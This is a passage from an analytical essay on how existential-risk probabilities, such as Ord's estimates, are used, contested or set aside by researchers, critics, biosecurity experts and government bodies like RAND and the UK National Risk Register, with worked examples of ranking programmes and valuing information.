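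Analysts can also model interactions explicitly. The calculation about hot years needed only one shared variable, but a Bayesian network can include many. Each link in the network requires an estimate, such as how often a food crisis leads to war between nuclear powers, and there is little data for estimates like these.

Futerman describes a way to choose between the approaches that Sandberg suggested, which pictures risks as a network with a tightly connected core and a loosely connected edge. Simple models work at the edge, but the connections at the core are too complex for anyone to separate the hazards. Asteroids would fit at the edge, because the chance of an impact doesn't depend on politics or trade, though the number of survivors might. War, food and climate change seem to belong near the core. Futerman adds that the usual worry about AI also fits the complex approach, since it involves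 a system that improves itself in a feedback loop and then acts unpredictably.

### Ranking without a total probability

Funders must still choose which problems to fund first. Cremer and Kemp accept this, and ask for a way to set priorities that relies more on evidence and that others can replicate. The alternatives to a table of hazards can help with some of these choices without an estimate of total risk.

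In the invented case, suppose that one programme would cut the chance of a double harvest failure from 40% to 36%, and another would build up grain reserves and cut the chance that a failure leads to war from 10% to 8%. The first reduces the risk from this route by a tenth and the second by a fifth. If they cost the same, the reserves reduce the risk twice as much for the money. This holds whether the chance that the war becomes an existential catastrophe is 2% or 0.02%, because that chance, the most speculative number in the calculation, cancels out. The comparison still needs estimates of what each programme would achieve, but those effects are easier to study than the end of civilisation.

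Counting the hazards that a measure addresses is less reliable. Suppose a programme to produce food without sunlight would prevent a tenth of the existential risk from nuclear war, supervolcanoes and asteroids. On Ord's figures, about 91% of that benefit would come from nuclear war, so a disarmament programme that cost the same and cut the nuclear risk by 12% would do more good, even though it addresses only one hazard. Avin and colleagues acknowledge that relevance to several risks doesn't by itself make a measure a higher priority, because probability, effectiveness and cost matter too.

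Comparing programmes on unrelated routes requires absolute probabilities. The grain reserves would lower existential risk by 0.016 percentage points, a fifth of 0.08%. To match that, an AI safety programme would have to reduce the risk from AI by only 0.16% of its present level if Ord's 10% is right, but by about 4% if the superforecasters' 0.38% is closer to the truth. Nobody can decide which programme is better from a description of systems and vulnerabilities without also taking a view on those figures. Futerman ended his talk by calling for pluralism, but he admitted that he didn't know how to reconcile it with effective altruism's commitment to setting priorities. A group of researchers called for pluralism again in a 2023 statement.

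## Finding out how specialists and official bodies treat the figures

Cremer and Kemp argue that methods for studying existential risk are not yet fit for purpose, but the views of two critics don't show what most specialists think. What people do with a published figure is better evidence than what they say about probabilities in general. They may cite it, use it to set priorities, try to improve it, or decline to use it. Citing it is the weakest sign of trust, since critics cite figures too. Boris Johnson quoted Ord at the United Nations, but that doesn't show that his government ever used Ord's table for planning.

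### The missing survey

Nobody appears to have published a representative survey of what existential-risk scholars think of these estimates. Surveys that ask for a probability can't substitute for one, because they tend to miss people who think the question can't be answered. A survey of trust in the estimates would have to ask something else, such as whether respondents would let Ord's table influence a grant. Its organisers would also struggle to list the field's members, many of whom work in ordinary university departments.

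Publications are easier to count. Florian Jehn and colleagues (2025) found about ten studies of global catastrophic or existential risk published in 2010 and about 150 in 2023. Early authors wrote mostly about natural hazards. Attention moved to climate change around 2010 and more recently to AI. The move to AI fits Ord's ranking of it as the largest risk, but researchers also follow funding and news. An author can also write about AI while rejecting every estimate of the danger.

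The published record may also understate specialists' doubts. In a forum post about their paper, Cremer and Kemp wrote that more than twenty people had reviewed it and that some had tried to stop its publication. Senior scholars told them privately that people could lose their funding for criticizing those central to effective altruism, though Cremer and Kemp did not know whether this fear was justified. Will MacAskill replied by offering to fund critical work, and another commenter wrote that whoever had predicted that funders would be angry did not speak for Open Philanthropy. But scholars who fear losing funding may stay silent even if the fear is unfounded. Some of the hostility to the paper had other causes, such as one commenter's view that it covered too much and asserted many of its points without arguing for them.

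### Two joint statements

Two public statements come closest to a collective view. The first, *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* (Futerman and colleagues, 2023), followed a workshop that the Oxford and Cambridge institutes held in May 2023. It asked the field to accept a wider range of methods, disciplines and moral views, and to let more people, instead of a few funders, have a say in which research gets support. It also asked for more work from subjects such as political science and archaeology, and a larger role for people outside the United States and northern Europe. It conceded that these changes would take time and money and make it harder for the field to agree on priorities.

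Eighteen people signed the statement. Seven gave an affiliation at Oxford or Cambridge, and others came from Stanford, Heidelberg, London and small research groups. The statement mentions quantification only in its footnotes. The main text lists matters on which the signatories disagree, including the aims of research, and a footnote gives the importance of probabilistic forecasts as an example. Another mentions disagreement about how far to rely on the credences of a few decision-makers. The signatories include S. J. Beard and Anders Sandberg, who have both worked on numerical estimates, and David Thorstad, a philosopher who thinks the best-known estimates are far too high. It would therefore be a mistake to cite the statement as a rejection of numerical estimates.

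Readers on the EA Forum were divided. One complained that the signatories never said which approaches deserved more attention and which deserved less. Another, who described internal discussions at the Cambridge centre, wrote that many of its staff were indifferent to, or disagreed with, the kind of dissent that effective altruists associate with the centre. According to this reader, the loudest dissenters leave little room for quieter ones. This is one person's impression, but it is a good reason not to assume that Luke Kemp's colleagues share his views. GCRI has published its own statement in favour of pluralism.

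In March 2024 CSER (2024) published the second joint statement, signed by 27 people, including Martin Rees, Jaan Tallinn, Kemp and Ord. The signatories call for openness about evidence and reasoning, and warn that false alarms can do great harm. Eminent academics once predicted famines that would kill hundreds of millions, and others claimed humanity was at risk of "degeneration". The campaigns that followed hurt people whom authorities judged unfit to make their own decisions about having children.

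The 2024 signatories describe scientific methods and peer review as essential for measuring a new threat, but they don't mention probabilities. Ord signed, so this omission can't mean that every signatory rejects his approach. Only three people signed both statements. People chose whether to sign, so neither group is a representative sample of the field.

### What biosecurity experts think

Thorstad (2023) made a much stronger claim in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, writing that most experts are deeply sceptical of Ord's estimate of a 1 in 30 chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics. Thorstad teaches at Vanderbilt University. In an interview with Pierson and Gibert, *#18 David Thorstad*, he said that he had never belonged to the effective altruism movement, although he spent three years at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute on a contract that required him to give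 half his time to longtermism. He remains an affiliate there, so he counts as an outsider with ties to the movement.

A commenter on Thorstad's post asked how he knew what most experts thought. The earlier posts in his series cited two papers, by seven authors in total, and a panel of four experts that one of those authors had convened. That makes eleven people at most, and Thorstad had not shown that they were typical of their profession. He replied that he considered the claim uncontroversial, and asked another commenter, Peeter Laas, to say so publicly. Laas has a doctorate in gene technology and spent 13 years on a European government's biological advisory board. He had already written that he could not see the risk coming anywhere near 1% by 2100 unless laboratories and dangerous pathogens spread unnecessarily. His comment adds one well-qualified sceptic but doesn't show what most experts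 think.

The experts Thorstad relied on include Catherine Jefferson, Filippa Lentzos and Claire Marris. Gizmodo's *Are The Threats From Synthetic Bioweapons Being Exaggerated?* reports that they challenged the idea that new technology makes it easy for amateurs to build biological weapons. They expected any terrorist to use an imperfect strain and a crude method of spreading it, and to kill far fewer people than popular scenarios suggest. Lentzos has also criticised Open Philanthropy's priorities. A forum post, *What are some reasons people think GCBRs deserve less attention*, quotes her calling global catastrophic biological risks (GCBRs) "extremely unlikely" and complaining that the funder's money was absorbing much of the field's experienced research staff.

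These remarks don't directly contradict Ord. Someone can expect the typical attack to be small and still put the chance of a disaster over a century at 3%. "Extremely unlikely" specifies no probability or period, so it could mean 1% a century or one in a billion. Another commenter, Steven Byrnes, objected that amateur biology may be far more dangerous in 2085 than in 2023, and that no study of present-day amateurs can rule this out. Vaccines and protective equipment should improve as well, so later technology won't necessarily favour the attacker.

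The nearest thing to a survey, the 2022 forecasting tournament, suggests instead that specialists are not deeply sceptical. The biosecurity experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen by 2100 was 1%, against 0.01% for the superforecasters. The experts' figure is almost a third of Ord's and concerns a narrower outcome. One critic pointed out that Thorstad had cited the superforecasters' figure in an earlier post but left out the experts' higher one. However, many of the tournament's experts had attended effective altruism meetups, and they may not have been typical of biosecurity specialists.

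Thorstad's better evidence comes from what specialists do. The US government commissioned a study of gain-of-function research in 2014, and the thousand-page report did not discuss existential risk. Its worst modelled case was 80 million deaths. The analysts may have considered extinction too improbable to mention or outside their task.

Secrecy makes expert opinion still harder to interpret. Thorstad told Pierson and Gibert that he had repeatedly asked effective altruists how a pandemic could cause an existential catastrophe, and that they had refused to explain because the details might help an attacker. The refusal may be sensible, but outside specialists can't endorse an argument they haven't seen. Some experienced specialists clearly doubt that biological attacks could end civilisation, but it is not known how many others agree.

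### RAND's assessment for the US government

According to Thorstad, planners who look 50 to 100 years ahead for governments and oil companies seldom rely on forecasts. Instead, they write scenarios for several possible futures, or use methods such as info-gap decision theory, which favours the option that would still work if their assumptions were badly wrong. A large American study partly supports his description.

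In 2022 Congress required the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years. They turned to RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, covered six hazards:

| Hazard | Likelihood given | Evidence behind it |
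|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet about 3 km across | Once every 10 million years | Geological record and observations of the sky |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 15,000 a year | Clear evidence of past eruptions, but an incomplete record |
| Warming of more than 4°C | Under 1% | Good near-term forecasts, weaker ones for later decades |
| Nuclear war this century | Other people's estimates, from negligible to over 80% | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less so |
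| Severe pandemic | None | Strong evidence that natural pandemics will increase, little on engineered ones |
| AI | None ("deeply uncertain") | Little data and little rigorous modelling |

These numbers leave out the chance that humanity never recovers, so none of them is an estimate of existential risk. An annual rate of 1 in 15,000 means about a 0.7% chance of a supereruption in a century. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from supereruptions at 1 in 10,000, which implies that about one supereruption in 67 would permanently destroy humanity's prospects. Willis and colleagues make no such estimate, and they report low confidence in what scientists know about how a disaster might lead to the collapse of civilisation or to extinction.

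They give two reasons for not concentrating on probabilities. The first is that evidence is too sparse for many of the hazards. AI is new, supereruptions are rare and long past, and scientists poorly understand how extreme warming would come about. Willis and colleagues doubt that structured elicitation would help with such risks, and they expect to have low confidence in any probability for them, whatever its source, for the foreseeable future. Beard and colleagues concluded almost the opposite and recommended structured elicitation, especially for AI. Both groups accept that the evidence is poor, but they disagree about whether a careful summary of expert opinion is better than no number.

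The second reason is that the hazards arise in very different ways. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's orbit, while leaders' decisions can change the chance of nuclear war within days. Willis and colleagues think ranking such hazards by probability would hide more than it revealed. They therefore ask the same questions about each one, including how it could cause a catastrophe, what harm would follow and what people could do about it. The answers show which steps from each hazard to catastrophe scientists understand and where someone could intervene.

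This approach lets officials act without a probability. For AI, the options that Willis and colleagues list include human oversight of risky decisions, the ability to withdraw a system that misbehaves, and a pause in development until safety protocols exist. But officials can't use a list of options to decide whether the next million dollars should go to AI or to pandemics. Willis and colleagues generally advise planning for hazards with adequate evidence and funding research on the others. In practice this sets priorities by the quality of the evidence, so if a very large danger stayed poorly understood for decades, governments would study it but have few plans for it.

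They do make some judgements of likelihood. They conclude that global catastrophic risk has been rising and will probably keep rising over the next decade, though for AI they can't say by how much. They also warn that low confidence is different from low probability. The blank for AI in their assessment means that they don't know how likely a catastrophe is, not that they think the risk is negligible.

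### Other official assessments

In 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon. Lathrop and Moon had also worked on the 2024 assessment. The three examined whether AI could cause extinction through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate heating of the climate, and what that would require. They concluded that extinction would be extremely hard to bring about but that they could not rule it out, and they gave no probability for it.

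RAND does use expert elicitation for a different question. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) ran an online Delphi study with 24 American specialists in AI technology and policy to find out which laws and policies would do most to make a catastrophe less likely. Experts can compare policies without agreeing on the overall risk, provided the policies address the same danger.

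The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), written by a large international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also gives no probability of extinction. It describes how people might lose control of AI systems and notes that experts disagree widely about how likely this is.

The British government's *National Risk Register* (2023) describes a reasonable worst case for each emergency and places it in one of five bands of likelihood. A pandemic gets 5–25% over five years. These cases are national emergencies, far short of extinction, and the register treats AI as a long-term problem without a band. The bands would also be too broad to distinguish most of the risks in Ord's table. If his risks were spread evenly over the century, AI would come to about 0.5% in five years and engineered pandemics to about 0.17%. The lowest band covers everything under 0.2%, so it would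 hold every named hazard in his table except AI.

*Hazards with Escalation Potential* (2023), which the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) produced with the International Science Council, deals explicitly with existential catastrophes. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a Geneva think tank with roots in effective altruism, paid for the publication's literature review and survey. Official interest in existential risk is therefore not always independent of effective altruism.

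### Specialists who calculate

Some people outside effective altruism have also produced estimates, including Martin Hellman, Jean-Marc Salotti and John Leslie, who published his long before the movement existed. Marc Lipsitch and Ron Fouchier both calculated the risk of a laboratory-made pandemic and reached very different answers. Except for Leslie and Salotti, these specialists estimated the chance of a war or a pandemic without saying how likely it was to be existential.

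GCRI's researchers, who have ties to the movement's funders, also calculate risks. GCRI's *Risk & Decision Analysis* lists a 2017 paper on how to represent experts' disagreement about superintelligent AI. It also lists a study of false nuclear alarms that Tony Barrett published through RAND in 2016, eight years before Willis and colleagues decided not to concentrate on probabilities.

Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, proposed a way to work out how much a better estimate is worth. He used a standard tool of decision analysis, the expected value of perfect information, which compares the best choice someone can make now with the choices they would make if they knew the answer. In an invented example, a funder has $100 million for one of two programmes:

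- **Programme A** would certainly lower the chance of a catastrophe by 0.02 percentage points.
- **Programme B** would lower it by 0.1 points if a disputed risk estimate is right, and by 0.001 points if it is wrong. The funder thinks the estimate has a 10% chance of being right.

The expected benefit of B is (10% × 0.1) + (90% × 0.001) = 0.0109 points, so the funder should choose A. If the funder could settle the dispute first, it would choose B when the estimate was right and A when it was wrong:

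(10% × 0.1) + (90% × 0.02) = 0.028 points

Knowing the answer raises the expected benefit by 40%. If A's benefits grow in proportion to spending, the funder would need another $40 million to do as well without that knowledge, so it should pay at most $40 million for research that settles the question. Real research rarely gives a certain answer, so it is worth less. Barrett applied the method to two types of near-Earth object, for which the data are unusually good. For AI, the funder would have to guess both the 10% and what each programme would achieve.

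### Three attitudes that look alike

A specialist might never use Ord's table because they think nobody can honestly give such probabilities, because they think Ord's are wrong, or because they do not need them. Their published work could look the same in each case.

Few people reject numerical estimates for every hazard. The infectious-disease specialists whom David Manheim interviewed at first refused to estimate the risk of an extreme pandemic, but their refusal concerned only that question. Willis and colleagues give a probability for asteroids but decline to give one for AI. Their objection depends on the evidence, so better evidence could remove it.

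Thorstad mainly rejects particular numbers. He is reluctant to give his own figure, but has said that if he had to, it would be a couple of orders of magnitude below Ord's 1 in 6, or roughly 1 in 600. He also objects to what he calls "regression to the inscrutable". As researchers found that asteroids, volcanoes and nuclear war were unlikely to end humanity, effective altruists came to attribute most of the risk to engineered pandemics and AI, which are much harder to study. Thorstad thinks the earlier findings should have lowered their estimates for pandemics and AI too.

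Thorstad accepts that if existential risk is high this century, most of it must come from hazards that are hard to study, but he argues that nobody has independent evidence that the total is high. Learning that asteroids are harmless should lower someone's estimate of the risk from AI only if the same habits of thought produced both fears, such as a tendency to believe any vivid story about the end of the world. Thorstad believes that this has happened, and cites earlier warnings about self-replicating nanotechnology. His critics can reply that some people in the movement also warned about pandemics before COVID-19.

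Indifference to the figures is the hardest attitude to detect. An epidemiologist has good reason to improve the monitoring of animal diseases whether the existential risk from pandemics is 3% or one in a million. She may never have read Ord, and her silence is not evidence for or against his figures. The figures may also make no difference to official planners if their job is to prepare for emergencies that a country can survive.

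The table applies these distinctions to some of the main specialists and bodies. "Ties" again means money from the movement's main funders.

| Who | Relation to effective altruism | What they do with the figures | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beard and colleagues, Cambridge | Outside, with ties | Collect and grade estimates, recommend better methods | Want better numbers |
| Baum, GCRI | Outside, with ties | Builds risk models, but gives no total when evidence is too weak | Wants numbers that could change a decision |
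| Hellman, Stanford | Outside, no known ties | Estimated the yearly risk of nuclear war | Uses his own numbers |
| Cremer and Kemp, Oxford and Cambridge | Ties through both employers | Criticise Ord's table, but use its ranking in their argument | Wary of numbers in general |
| Thorstad, Vanderbilt | Outside, with ties | Argues that leading estimates are far too high | Rejects particular numbers |
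| Lentzos, King's College London | Outside, critical of Open Philanthropy | Calls global biological catastrophe extremely unlikely, without a figure | Rejects the priority others give it |
| Willis and colleagues, RAND | Outside, with ties: RAND had taken Open Philanthropy grants, though the US government paid for this study | Give rates for some events, none for AI or pandemics | Reject numbers where evidence is sparse |
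| British government | Outside | Puts national emergencies in bands of likelihood | Apparently indifferent to estimates of extinction |

These entries are examples, so they can't show how common each attitude is. Most of these people and bodies use probabilities for at least some hazards, and none relies on Ord's figures to divide money between causes.
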